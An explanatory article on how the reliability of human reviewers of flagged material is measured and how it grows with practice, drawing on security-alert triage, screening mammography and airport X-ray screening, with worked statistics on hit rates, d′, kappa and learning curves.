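# How long human reviewers take to judge machine-flagged material reliably

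## What reviewers of flagged material do, and how their reliability is measured

An automated system flags items as possibly important or harmful, and human reviewers decide which of them matter. Intelligence agencies review intercepted messages this way, hospitals and airports review X-ray images, and companies review warnings about their computer networks. AI developers have recently begun to review transcripts, which record an AI system's instructions, output and actions.

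The process is similar across fields. A monitor, the automated system that checks a stream of material (often an AI model), flags an item. A reviewer, called an analyst or a screener in some professions, examines the item and its context, then either dismisses it or escalates it, meaning passes it on for investigation or action. New reviewers probably do this less well than practised ones, and an organisation that depends on the work needs to know how long the difference lasts. Measuring that requires first defining good performance, which is surprisingly difficult because real cases are rare.

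### One alert, from flag to decision

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computer network for attacks, usually around the clock. Detection programs raise flags, called alerts, and analysts review them in tiers. According to the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), tier-1 analysts do the first sorting, tier-2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier-3 analysts hunt for threats and do forensic work. Tier-1 analysts either close or escalate each alert, and most alerts go no further. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that the vast majority of alerts do not correspond to threats that anyone could act on.

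Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, asked ten newly hired tier-1 analysts at the Eindhoven Security Hub, a commercial centre, to judge 80 alerts each. Five worked in the centre's usual way. The other five followed a fixed sequence of checks that three senior analysts had agreed on. One alert was for possible Dridex malware, because a detection rule had matched a JA3 fingerprint, which records how a program opens an encrypted connection.

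An analyst who follows the sequence first checks how specific the rule is, how old it is, and whether the machine is in the part of the network the customer wants watched. The analyst then looks at the alert's history and any other alerts from the same machines at about the same time. After that, the analyst reads the logs and the traffic, finds out what kind of machine is involved, and checks whether its behaviour changed afterwards. Finally, the analyst asks what the attack was, whether it succeeded, and what it would mean for this customer.

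Two analysts without the sequence dismissed the Dridex alert. In their experience, fingerprint alerts had nearly always proved false, and this one involved only nine packets of traffic. Analysts with the sequence looked at surrounding alerts, noticed that the same address appeared in an alert about a backdoor, and escalated. One of them said, "It's weird. JA3 is never interesting for us." The centre's tier-2 analyst, who labelled a sample of the alerts blind, also thought it worth escalating.

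*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) draws on triage work its researchers did inside a security centre. It reports that analysts repeatedly gathered the same sorts of evidence from several systems, but still relied on local knowledge to make the final decision. For example, a burst of scanning from one address can be an attack in one network and a scheduled security test in another.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstruct a November 2021 attack on the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications that helps show why reviewers' decisions matter. At 03:42 the attacker entered a database server using a username that had no password. The break-in triggered no alert. Two minutes later the server began to scan outside machines, which triggered the first alert. An analyst recognised the incident and disconnected the server at 07:11. By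 then there had been 1,101 related alerts, among nearly 18,000 that day. The same attacker had scanned the network on five days in the preceding month and triggered five alerts, which drew no attention.

### How many alerts, and how few attacks

The same researchers counted all 115.6 million alerts from the supercomputing centre's network monitor over roughly four years. The daily average was about 134,000 between April 2018 and August 2020 and about 24,000 between December 2020 and July 2022. They also sorted the alerts from the later period by cause. About 27% came from failed attack attempts. Another 49% were "benign triggers", alerts that fired correctly on behaviour with a legitimate explanation, such as a security test by a hired firm. The researchers could not determine the cause of 24%. Of the 14.4 million alerts in that period, 1,114, or about 0.01%, were tied to attacks that broke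 into a system or did damage.

The 0.01% figure rests on three attacks, and the database break-in alone produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. Without it, the share would be about one in a million. The figure could also be too low, because the undetermined quarter could contain attacks that nobody noticed. So 0.01% is a fair indication of how rare real cases are in one centre with an unusually open network, but not much more.

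Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the later alerts, which left about 13,800 a day for people. Kersten and colleagues estimated that a proper assessment takes ten minutes. At that pace, 13,800 alerts would take 2,300 hours of work every day, and the supercomputing centre's security team had nine members. The ten-minute estimate comes from a different centre, but even a much shorter time would have left the team unable to examine every alert as thoroughly as the Dridex alert was examined. In practice, teams group, filter and skim alerts, and what remains forms the reviewer's queue.

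A reviewer can also judge only what the monitor has flagged. Four of the eleven successful attacks during the period of the alert data were discovered without the network alerts, through the owners of the hijacked accounts or through other tools and parties. Perfect review of the alerts would not have caught those four, so a fair measure of a reviewer's reliability excludes them.

### Hits, false alarms and the trouble with rare cases

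Prevalence is the share of items in the reviewer's queue that are real cases. The hit rate is the share of real cases that the reviewer calls real, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer calls real. Psychologists developed signal detection theory around these quantities, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets it out in practical form.

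The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer an impression of some strength. Real cases mostly give stronger impressions than harmless items, but the bell curves for the two groups overlap. The reviewer says yes whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. With a lower criterion, the reviewer says yes to more real cases (hits) but also to more harmless items (false alarms). The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and it does not depend on the criterion. A reviewer who cannot tell real cases from harmless items has a d′ of zero.

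Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give the formula:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For a reviewer with 80% hits and 10% false alarms, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 2.12. The usual measure of the criterion, c, is its distance from the point where the two curves cross. It equals −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], which is 0.22 here. A positive value means the reviewer leans towards no, in this case slightly.

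This reviewer's d′ of 2.12 is respectable, but at a prevalence of 1%, most of the items the reviewer calls real are harmless. Among 1,000 items, ten are real and the reviewer recognises eight of them. The reviewer also mistakes 99 of the 990 harmless items, or a tenth, for real ones. So only eight of the 107 items that the reviewer calls real are correctly identified, or about 7.5%. The table compares this reviewer with the one in Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, who has almost the same sensitivity and a much lower criterion, and with somebody who dismisses everything unread.

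| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Real cases found (of 10) | Harmless items called real (of 990) | Share of "real" calls that are right | Share of all decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reviewer | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 90% |
| Ready reviewer | 93% | 31% | 2.00 | −0.50 | 9.3 | 305 | 3% | 69% |
| Dismisses everything | 0% | 0% | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0 | none made | 99% |

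The last column shows why "percent correct" is close to useless for this kind of work: the person who does nothing scores highest.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the same arithmetic to detection programs. If a test is right 99% of the time and the condition affects one person in 10,000, only about 1% of positive results are genuine. At the supercomputing centre's rate of 0.01%, only about eight of every 10,000 cases escalated by the cautious reviewer in the table would be real. Axelsson feared that operators who see mostly false alarms stop taking any alarm seriously. He based this on research in power stations and other industrial plants, because no one had yet tested it in computer security.

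The hit rate depends on both sensitivity and criterion, so a change in the hit rate alone is weak evidence of a change in skill. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov write that no one could explain this until it emerged that the radiologists differed partly in how readily they said yes. The remedy was to have them read all the images with a low criterion, then reread the positives with a high one. Factory quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items later in a shift, usually because their criterion changes. A reviewer may therefore score differently in the morning and the afternoon with no change in ability.

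In the Eindhoven experiment, five analysts worked with a fixed sequence and five without it. On the alerts for which the researchers had a right answer, those with the sequence recognised 88.6% of the real cases and those without it 65.9%. Both groups had a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. By the formula above, d′ was about 2.8 with the sequence and 2.0 without it, but the real gain in sensitivity may be somewhat smaller. Only 50 of the 200 alerts had a label. On the rest, the totals that Kersten and colleagues published imply that analysts with the sequence escalated 25 times in 300 and the others 15 times in 300, so perhaps the sequence also made people readier to escalate. The researchers also gave the sequence, along with extra training, to the first five recruits rather than to a random half.

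d′ has its own weak point. It is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov warn that equal width is a doubtful assumption. Yes-or-no decisions cannot show whether it holds. For that, reviewers have to say how sure they are, on a scale, which is a cheap thing to add to a review form.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Organisations often have no right answers to check reviewers against, so they compare reviewers with each other. The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which two reviewers agree, but rare cases distort it just as they distort percent correct.

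Suppose two reviewers go through the same 1,000 items. Each marks ten as harmful, and five of these are the same. They agree on those five and on the 985 that neither marked, so on 99% of the items. Yet whenever one of them sees harm, the other shares the view only half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that would arise by luck:

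κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both had picked their ten items at random, they would both dismiss an item 98.01% of the time (0.99 × 0.99) and both mark it 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), so they would agree 98.02% of the time by chance. Kappa is then (0.9900 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.50. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two reviewers whose ten items did not overlap would still agree on 98% of items, with a kappa just below zero.

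Kappa measures consistency, and reviewers can agree on a wrong answer, as the two analysts who dismissed the Dridex alert did. Kappa also depends on prevalence, so a value from a queue where one item in three is real can't be compared directly with a value from a queue where one in a hundred is.

### Where the right answers come from

Computing a hit rate requires knowing which items were real. Reviewers are scored against a reference judgement, the answer treated as correct, which security researchers have obtained in several ways. Yang and colleagues used forensic reports that the centre's staff wrote after each successful attack. These reports are as close to a known outcome as the field gets, but the investigations took 53 days on average. Kersten and colleagues planted recorded malware traffic in the data to ensure that it contained real cases, then relied on the labels of a single tier-2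 analyst. The analyst labelled only a quarter of the alerts because the centre could not spare the time for more.

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, took six past alarms from a security operations centre in the German-speaking countries and checked each against incident records and the register of machines. The answer they recorded for one alarm, about a Windows connectivity check, still looks doubtful. Their table of cases lists it as a trivial false alarm, but a footnote to the results describes it as a true alarm because the machine should never have produced such traffic. Nine of the twelve analysts called it false and three called it true, so if the footnote is correct, the share of right decisions across the study falls from 83% to 75%.

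Small errors in the reference judgement distort reviewers' scores most when real cases are rare. If 10 of 1,000 items are real cases, an expert who recognises all of them but wrongly marks 1% of the harmless items as real will mark about 20 items as real, and about half of those labels will be false. A flawless reviewer scored against these labels would appear to have a hit rate of about 50%.

Experts also disagree for legitimate reasons. Radu, Kersten and colleagues (2025), in *A Test Tool to Evaluate the Skill Sets of Tier-1 Security Analysts*, asked trainees to rate the risk of an event on a five-step scale and also accepted answers one step from the official one, since risk is partly a matter of opinion. Moosmann and colleagues had three researchers judge the analysts' explanations. The researchers agreed on 82% of the codes (raw agreement, from which kappa cannot be calculated) and settled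 the rest by discussion, with one of them having the final say. Discussion produces a single answer for every item but hides which items were doubtful. It seems better to keep the first, independent judgements and to score reviewers separately on the cases where the experts agreed, because a reviewer who disagrees with a divided panel has not clearly made a mistake.

### Cleared, reliable, expert

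Statements about how long a reviewer takes to train can refer to any of three quite different moments.

Clearance to work alone is an administrative decision, and its timing depends on staffing needs and custom as well as skill. After a reviewer completes a course and a supervisor signs off, the reviewer starts closing items without a second check. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, the researchers gave their software only to analysts with good experience "as determined by the SOC managers". That judgement may have been sound, but it was not a measurement. The Eindhoven analysts who worked without the fixed sequence had received the centre's normal training for tier-1 work, yet they missed 15 of the 44 real cases they were given.

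Time to reliability is the time from starting the work until accuracy reaches a stated numerical standard, such as 75% hits with no more than 10% false alarms, and stays there. The twelve full-time analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested had about five minutes for each alarm. They made the right decision in 83% of cases, but gave both a right decision and a correct explanation in only 31%. The same analysts would therefore seem much further along in their development under a standard that covers decisions alone than under one that also requires a usable reason.

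Expertise is an even vaguer term. In practice, an expert tends to be someone whose colleagues bring them hard cases and use their answers as the reference judgement. The three senior analysts who drew up the Eindhoven sequence had more than four, ten and fifteen years of experience. However, long experience does not guarantee expertise. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, one participant with over ten years in information technology gave some of the weakest explanations, and neither experience nor confidence was reliably associated with good ones. With twelve participants, the study could have detected only a strong relationship.

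Radu and colleagues came closest to following reviewers through these stages. They built tests for three points: recruitment, the end of initial training, and three months into the job. Three students took the first test and two completed the series. Between the end of initial training and the three-month mark, one student's score rose from 61 to 66 out of 92 and the other's from 71 to 80. The largest gains were in writing to fellow analysts. Without the two communication tasks, the first student's score fell from 41 to 38 out of 62 and the second's rose from 51 to 53. The results cannot support a general finding because only two trainees completed the series and the questions changed each time, and the researchers meant only to demonstrate the test. The test also measures knowledge and skills rather than decisions on live alerts, and it has no pass mark, so it cannot be used to determine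 how long reviewers take to become reliable.

### Showing reliability takes time of its own

Even a reviewer who is reliable from the start cannot show it within a day, because the hit rate depends only on real cases, and these arrive slowly.

The standard formula for the number of cases needed to estimate a proportion p, with 95% confidence and a margin of error m, is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m². For a hit rate of about 75% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.01, or 72 real cases. If 1% of flags are real cases, the reviewer has to judge 7,200 flags to see 72 of them. At 50 flags a day, which is more than a full day's work at ten minutes each, that takes 144 working days, or close to seven months.

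Most analysts at the Eindhoven centre are student interns who stay four to six months, so they would leave before anyone knew how good they were. The supercomputing centre had eleven successful attacks in about four years, so a single reviewer who saw every one would need about 25 years to reach 72.

Small samples can make analysts' abilities look more different than they are. Each Eindhoven analyst faced between eight and eleven real cases with a label. The lowest scorer recognised three of eight (95% range about 14% to 69%), and one of the highest recognised eight of nine (about 57% to 98%). The two ranges overlap, and Kersten and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between individual analysts.

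False-alarm rates are much easier to estimate, because harmless items are plentiful. Estimating a 10% false-alarm rate to within two percentage points takes 864 harmless items, which the same reviewer sees in about 18 days. A team that watches its figures will quickly learn which reviewers escalate too much, but will learn only much later which ones miss cases. If it acts on what it knows so far, it will push reviewers towards a high criterion for escalating, and it won't see the resulting missed cases in its figures for months.

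Adding real cases to the queue on purpose gets around the shortage. Seeded items are test cases with known answers, placed in the queue without the reviewer's knowledge. They can also be used for teaching, but here they supply the missing denominator, a known number of real cases. If one item in every 20 is a seeded real case, a reviewer who handles 50 items a day sees an average of 2.5 a day and reaches 72 in about 29 working days. Reducing the margin of error from ten points to five would take four times as many cases, 288, and about 115 working days.

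Pooling a reviewer's results over several weeks also obscures any learning during that time. A reviewer who starts at 60% and ends at 90% may score 75% overall, which reflects neither their early nor their later performance. Any shorter window tracks the change better but gives a less precise estimate at each point.

Seeding has drawbacks too. Somebody has to make the items convincing. Kersten and colleagues, for example, rewrote the addresses in recorded attack traffic so that it would appear to come from the customer's own machines. Seeding also makes the cases that reviewers should confirm more common. If they normally make up 1% of the queue, seeding one case in 20 raises their share to about 6%. If reviewers become readier to say yes as a result, their hit rate will be higher on the seeded queue than it would be on the ordinary one. A team can check for this by varying the seeding rate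 between periods and seeing whether the false-alarm rate, which it can measure quickly, rises and falls with it.

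## How accuracy grows with practice

Breast cancer screening has some of the best long-run records of how reviewers improve. Radiologists examine mammograms (breast X-rays) from women without symptoms and recall a woman for further tests if something looks suspicious. They examine every image, not only those a machine has flagged, but real cases are rare here too. Cancer registries later show which women had the disease, so researchers can check the radiologists' decisions against something close to a known outcome. Researchers have also followed airport X-ray screeners for several years, mostly through tests.

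### Mammogram readers learn to raise fewer false alarms

In *When Radiologists Perform Best*, Miglioretti, Gard and colleagues (2009) examined 231 American radiologists who interpreted about 1.6 million screening mammograms at 280 facilities between 1996 and 2005. They grouped the mammograms by the radiologist's years in practice and adjusted for differences between patients and between radiologists. They also separated radiologists who had completed a fellowship in breast imaging (specialist training after residency) from those who had not.

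Radiologists without a fellowship improved most in their first three years. Their odds of raising a false alarm fell by 11% to 15% a year, with no measurable loss in the hit rate. (Medical papers call the hit rate "sensitivity", but it is a different quantity from d′.) Three years of such declines would lower a 10% false-alarm rate to about 7%. First-year radiologists recalled 33 women for every cancer they found, compared with 24 for those with three years' experience and 19 for those with 20 years' experience.

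Radiologists with a fellowship in breast imaging had no learning curve once in practice and reached desirable performance goals in their first year. They had probably done the same learning earlier, under supervision. But doctors choose their fellowships, and those who chose breast imaging may have been better at it or keener on it from the start. In *Variability in interpretive performance at screening mammography*, which covered about a million mammograms, fellowship-trained radiologists had 2.3 times the odds of recognising a cancer and higher overall accuracy, but they also raised more false alarms. The fellowship therefore seems to be associated with both better discrimination and a greater readiness to call a mammogram abnormal.

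Years are a crude measure of practice because some radiologists read far more mammograms than others. Solveig Roth Hoff and colleagues instead measured practice by the number of readings, analysing 2.4 million readings by 121 radiologists in Norway's national programme between 2006 and 2016, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography*. In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting reviews cases before a woman is recalled. The rates in the table come from AuntMinnieEurope's *Is there a sweet spot for mammography volume*, and the values of d′ and the criterion c are calculated from them using the formulas of signal detection theory.

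| Readings so far | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | False-alarm rate after consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 89% | 6.7% | 2.7 | 0.14 | 2.7% |
| 20,000 | 89% | 3.6% | 3.0 | 0.29 | 2.2% |
| 100,000 | 88% | 3.2% | 3.0 | 0.34 | 2.2% |
| 180,000 | 85% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.48 | 2.4% |

Up to about 20,000 readings, the radiologists became better at telling cancers from harmless images. After that, d′, which measures this ability, hardly changed. False alarms kept falling because readers wanted more evidence before they recalled anyone, and eventually they missed more cancers as a result. The d′ calculation uses rounded figures and assumes bell curves of equal width, so it could hide small changes.

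The median radiologist in the Norwegian data read 4,492 mammograms a year, according to Radiology Business. At that pace, 20,000 readings take about four and a half years. The consensus meeting helped make up for inexperience by cutting the false-alarm rate of readers with 500 readings from 6.7% to 2.7%, close to the rate for much more practised colleagues.

Both ends of the Norwegian curve may mislead. RSNA describes the running total as readings during the study, so a radiologist who already had years of practice in 2006 would also have started at zero. If the low counts mix veterans with beginners, beginners probably raise more false alarms than the table shows. At the high end, the average radiologist contributed fewer than 20,000 readings. Anyone who reached 180,000 within the study must have read more than 16,000 a year, and Hoff's group found that hit rates dropped among people who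 read more than 10,000 a year, which Hoff suspected was due to fatigue. The 85% in the last row may therefore reflect overwork more than long experience.

Other evidence suggests that experienced readers shift their criterion. Hovda, Sagstad and colleagues (2024), in *Initial interpretation scores of screening mammograms and cancer detection in BreastScreen Norway*, found that radiologists who had read more mammograms gave the lowest suspicion score to a larger share of examinations. They may have recognized normal tissue better, applied a higher criterion, or both. An earlier American analysis, *Accuracy of screening mammography interpretation by characteristics of radiologists* (2004), found no evidence that reading volume or experience improved performance, but said they might change the threshold for calling a mammogram positive.

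### Why hit rates barely move

A radiologist may read mammograms for 20 years without becoming noticeably better at finding cancer. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm (2019), in *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, suggest that readers may learn to recognise cancers and to dismiss harmless findings through two separate processes. Consensus meetings and follow-up tests show readers their false alarms, because most women they recall turn out to be healthy. Missed cancers are harder to learn from. Miglioretti et al., who studied sets of test images, note that radiologists have limited opportunities to find out what happened to the women they did or did not recall.

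Cancers are also too rare to provide much practice. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm give a rate of three to five per 1,000 screening examinations. American rules require a new reader to interpret 240 mammograms within six months, which on average would include about one cancer. Readers must then interpret 960 mammograms in two years, which would include three to five. At that pace, someone can learn to recognize normal variation but can hardly learn what a cancer looks like. People also tend to miss rare targets for other reasons.

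The scarcity of real cases also limits researchers. A fair estimate of a reader's hit rate requires about 72 real cases, and a reader would have to interpret between 14,400 and 24,000 screening mammograms to see that many. A modest improvement could therefore go unnoticed for years. The flat hit rates in the American and Norwegian data rule out large average gains but not small ones.

Early training can also raise hit rates before readers learn what to dismiss. In *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography*, 15 Mexican radiographers, who normally take the images but do not interpret them, trained with radiologists for six months and then judged a difficult set of 110 cases. Their median hit rate was 73.3%, comparable to that of American radiologists who had taken the same test. They would have seemed ready on that measure alone, but their median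 false-alarm rate was 49.5%, higher than the radiologists'.

### Airport screeners improve, to different levels

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns, knives, explosive devices and other prohibited items. An analysis funded by the Canadian Air Transport Security Authority covered 5,717 screeners over four years. They took a competency test every year and, between tests, practised for varying amounts of time on training software that adapted to their performance. Screeners improved strongly with training for all four kinds of item, both when researchers compared people who had trained for different amounts of time and when they followed the same people from year to year.

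The agreement between them is useful because better or keener screeners may simply train more, which could explain differences between people but not a rise in one person's scores. However, the screeners practised on training software, and the researchers measured the effect with a test. When the study began, the country's checkpoints did not yet have threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into the images of real bags as seeded items. It is uncertain how much of the improvement carried over to the checkpoint. In mammography, Miglioretti et al. note that earlier studies disagree on whether test scores match accuracy in clinical practice.

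Screeners also differ in how accurate they can become with practice. *Increased Detection Performance in Airport Security Screening Using the X-Ray ORT* (Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger, 2006) describes a test in which job applicants viewed 256 X-ray images, half of which contained a gun or a knife. Some weapons appeared at an unusual angle, some lay under other objects, and some were in crowded bags. According to Hardmeier and colleagues, how well people cope with these difficulties depends partly on training and partly on individual ability.

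Results from working screeners support this. Scores on the test correlated at more than 0.5 with how well screeners detected projected threats on the job, so the test accounted for at least a quarter of the variation between them. Large differences between screeners remained fairly stable even after years of work. Two people with the same experience of the same work can therefore plateau at different levels, and one may plateau below the employer's standard, in which case more practice would not make that person reliable.

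### Experience carries over to similar material

Experienced reviewers do not always have to relearn their skill when their equipment changes. Digital breast tomosynthesis combines several X-ray pictures of the breast into thin layers that the radiologist can scroll through. Miglioretti, Abraham and colleagues (2019), in *Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, followed 104 American radiologists who switched to tomosynthesis from ordinary digital mammography. Federal rules required only eight hours of extra training.

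The radiologists recalled 10.4% of women in the year before they switched to tomosynthesis and 9.4% afterwards. The rate fell within each radiologist's first 400 tomosynthesis examinations and did not fall significantly further over the next 1,600. Cancer detection rates did not change significantly either, although those estimates were much less precise. Miglioretti and colleagues were not surprised, because the new images look much like the old ones and radiologists already knew how to scroll through layered scans.

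Breast MRI, which uses magnetic fields instead of X-rays, is a bigger change. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, British mammogram readers new to MRI were still less accurate than experienced MRI readers after one day of training, but they improved as they worked through the test images. The comparison suggests that how long reviewers take to learn depends partly on how closely the new material resembles what they already know, though the two studies differed in too many ways to say how much.

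### The learning curve as a formula

Psychologists have tried to describe the effect of practice with a single equation. A common version, written here for errors, is:

error after n items = plateau + (starting error − plateau) × n^(−b)

The starting error is the error rate on the first item, the plateau is the rate the reviewer approaches after very long practice, and b sets how quickly the gap between them closes. This is a power curve because it raises the number of items to a power.

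Suppose a reviewer's error rate starts at 30% and plateaus at 8%, and b is 0.3. These numbers are invented for illustration. The initial gap is 22 points. To get within two points of the plateau, the reviewer has to shrink the gap by a factor of 11, so n^0.3 must equal 11, and n is 11^(1/0.3), or about 2,960 items. At 50 items a day, that takes 59 working days. Getting within one point takes about 29,800 items, or nearly 600 working days, because halving the remaining gap multiplies the total number of items needed by about ten.

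The answer depends heavily on b. With a b of 0.4, the reviewer would get within two points after about 400 items, or eight working days, but with a b of 0.2 it would take about 161,000 items, or more than 3,200 working days. Forecasting time to reliability from this formula therefore requires a good estimate of b, which is hard to get from a few weeks of noisy results.

The shape of the curve is also in dispute. An exponential curve replaces n^(−b) with e^(−rn), where r is the learning rate and e is about 2.718. Each item then removes the same proportion of the error that practice can still remove, whereas on a power curve that proportion shrinks with practice. In the table, both curves have the same start and plateau, and r is set so that they meet at 2,960 items.

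| Items judged | Working days | Error on the power curve | Error on the exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 14.8% | 29.1% |
| 250 | 5 | 12.2% | 26.0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| 2,960 | 59 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 6,000 | 120 | 9.6% | 8.2% |

On the power curve, the reviewer is nearly as accurate after one month as after three, but keeps improving slowly. On the exponential curve, the reviewer is still poor after a month and has almost finished learning by the sixth month. Accuracy comes within one point of the plateau after 76 working days on the exponential curve and nearly 600 on the power curve.

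In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) recount the dispute over whether a power curve or an exponential curve better describes improvement with practice. Newell and Rosenbloom (1981) fitted both curves to 15 experiments, on tasks from motor skills to problem solving, and the power curve was the better fit every time. But they had averaged the participants' results first. When Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) fitted the curves to each person separately across 17 data sets, the exponential curve was the better fit for most people.

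When people learn at different speeds, averaging their exponential learning curves can produce something like a power curve. Suppose two invented reviewers both start 22 points above their plateau, and one halves the gap every 500 items while the other takes 5,000. Their average gap shrinks by 28% over the first 500 items, when both are learning, but by only 7% between items 5,000 and 5,500, when only the slow learner is still improving. The average improvement slows in percentage terms even though each reviewer's own gap keeps shrinking at a constant percentage rate. A team's average curve is therefore a poor guide to when any one member will become reliable.

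Evans and colleagues then compared both curves with versions that allow a slow start. Their delayed exponential curve, in terms of errors, is:

error after n items = plateau + (starting error − plateau) × (τ + 1) / (τ + e^(rn))

A τ (tau) of zero gives the ordinary exponential curve, and a larger τ means a longer delay before improvement speeds up. This version did best in a clear majority of the tasks examined. If the exponential reviewer in the table had a τ of 10, their error rate would still be about 28% after 20 working days, and they would need 116 days to get within two points of the plateau. A supervisor who judged this reviewer after a month would see almost no progress, even though the reviewer would eventually do well.

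These researchers fitted their curves to response times, mostly in laboratory tasks much simpler than review, so errors in reviewing may not follow the same law. For example, a power curve with a plateau of 2.8% and a b of about 0.43 passes through the Norwegian false-alarm rates at 500, 20,000 and 100,000 readings, as a curve with three adjustable numbers nearly always can. But it predicts 3.1% at 180,000 readings, where the reported rate is 2.3%. A shift in criterion or a difference between readers, neither of which the formula includes, could account for the gap.

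### Speed can improve while accuracy does not

Repeating a task makes people faster at it whether or not their answers are right. Evans and colleagues describe one explanation, which is that people work out an answer at first and later remember it. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of similar alerts can dismiss the next one from memory, which saves time and is usually correct. But if the remembered answer is wrong for some cases, practice makes reviewers faster at giving the wrong answer too, and only feedback is likely to correct it. The two Eindhoven analysts who dismissed the Dridex alert were relying on this kind of experience.

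Speed therefore needs a measure of its own. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, point out that signal detection theory cannot describe it, because the theory assumes that everyone inspects an image for a fixed time. They paired the theory with a model by Drury that divides the time screeners spend on a bag into searching the image and deciding about what they find. Researchers compared two large groups of screeners at a European airport, and the group that had trained for six months detected more threats. Training also affected how long screeners took, particularly the time they did not spend searching.

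Accuracy and speed can also change independently. CASRA (2017), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, reported that screeners used to flat X-ray images could interpret rotatable three-dimensional ones largely without training. The new images took about four seconds longer each, whether or not screeners had previous experience with them. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists worked through a training set with immediate feedback and then a second set. Their reading time did not change significantly, but they recognised more cancers in the second set. They also raised so many more false alarms that their overall ability to distinguish cancer from non-cancer fell slightly.

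A new reviewer who starts closing twice as many items a day may have become more skilled or may have started skipping checks. The increase is evidence of learning only if the reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate hold steady on items with known answers.

### Why years of service are a poor guide

There is only weak evidence that the longest-serving reviewers are the most accurate. Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, gave 200 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, to 21 radiologists who read mammograms routinely and seven who did not. The hit rate had a statistically significant association with the share of working time a reader spent on breast radiology, but not with years of practice. Readers who spent more than a quarter of their time on breast radiology recognised 86% of cancers, compared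 with 78% for the rest, but they also raised more false alarms (35% against 30%).

Clerkin, Brennan and colleagues (*Symposium Mammographicum 2023*) tested 22 British radiography practitioners on 60 cases. Hit rates varied significantly with years in the role, but also with weekly volume, annual volume and the length of reading sessions. With so few people and so many overlapping factors, it is hard to know which characteristics mattered. Allegretto, in *Breast imaging reader characteristics impact performance*, reports on a review of such studies by Dennis Jay Wong and colleagues, who found mixed results and no single characteristic that explained performance.

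Part of the reason is that reviewers get very different amounts of practice in a year. Radiology Business reports that radiologists in the Norwegian programme did between 153 and 19,500 readings a year. At the lowest rate, ten years of service would bring about 1,500 readings, which the busiest radiologist completes in a month. The curves above also flatten, so the difference between two and four years of experience may matter more than the difference between 12 and 14, which has no effect. In a team made up mostly of veterans, years of service would then predict accuracy poorly, even if everyone had learned a great deal at the start. Reviewers also level off at different accuracies, which further obscures the relationship. The middle half of American radiologists had hit rates from 74.5% to 92.3%, a spread far larger than any gain with experience that the mammography studies detected. Intelligence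 agencies often state training periods in months or years, which likewise doesn't show how much practice someone has had unless the number of cases judged is also given.

Comparisons between novices and veterans have a more serious problem, survivorship bias, because the veterans are only the people who stayed. Suppose a team has ten recruits, five with a hit rate of 70% and five with 90%, so that the average is 80%, and none of them ever improves. If four of the weaker recruits leave within two years, the average rises to about 87%, and the team appears to have learned. If four of the stronger recruits leave for promotion instead, the average falls to about 73%, and experience appears to have made the team worse. A centre that promotes its best tier-1 analysts to tier 2 could easily produce this apparent decline.

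AuntMinnie's *Does gender, experience influence reader FP rates in mammography screening* reports that radiologists who had graduated longer ago raised fewer false alarms. One explanation the researchers offered is that current training puts more weight on catching every cancer and less on avoiding false alarms. If so, today's novices may not reach the same low rate of false alarms even after as many years of practice.

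These problems affect how far the American figures of 33, 24 and 19 recalls per cancer can describe the course of a career. Miglioretti and colleagues had ten years of data for their 2009 analysis, so they could not follow any radiologist from the first year to the twentieth. The figure for 20 years' experience comes from radiologists who were still reading mammograms after 20 years and who had trained in an earlier period. Adjusting for differences between radiologists helps, but it cannot supply results for those who had already left. The decline over the first three years is more reliable than the later one because individual radiologists could contribute data to all of those years.

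Following the same person over time is a better design because it removes fixed differences between people. In the tomosynthesis study, Miglioretti and colleagues compared each radiologist's results only with that radiologist's own earlier results. This design still leaves out people who do not stay long enough. The researchers excluded 115 of the 219 radiologists who had used tomosynthesis at the participating facilities because they had too few readings. Most of the 115 were temporary staff covering for absent colleagues. The flat curve describes regular readers, and a team that relies on short-term staff cannot assume it applies to them.

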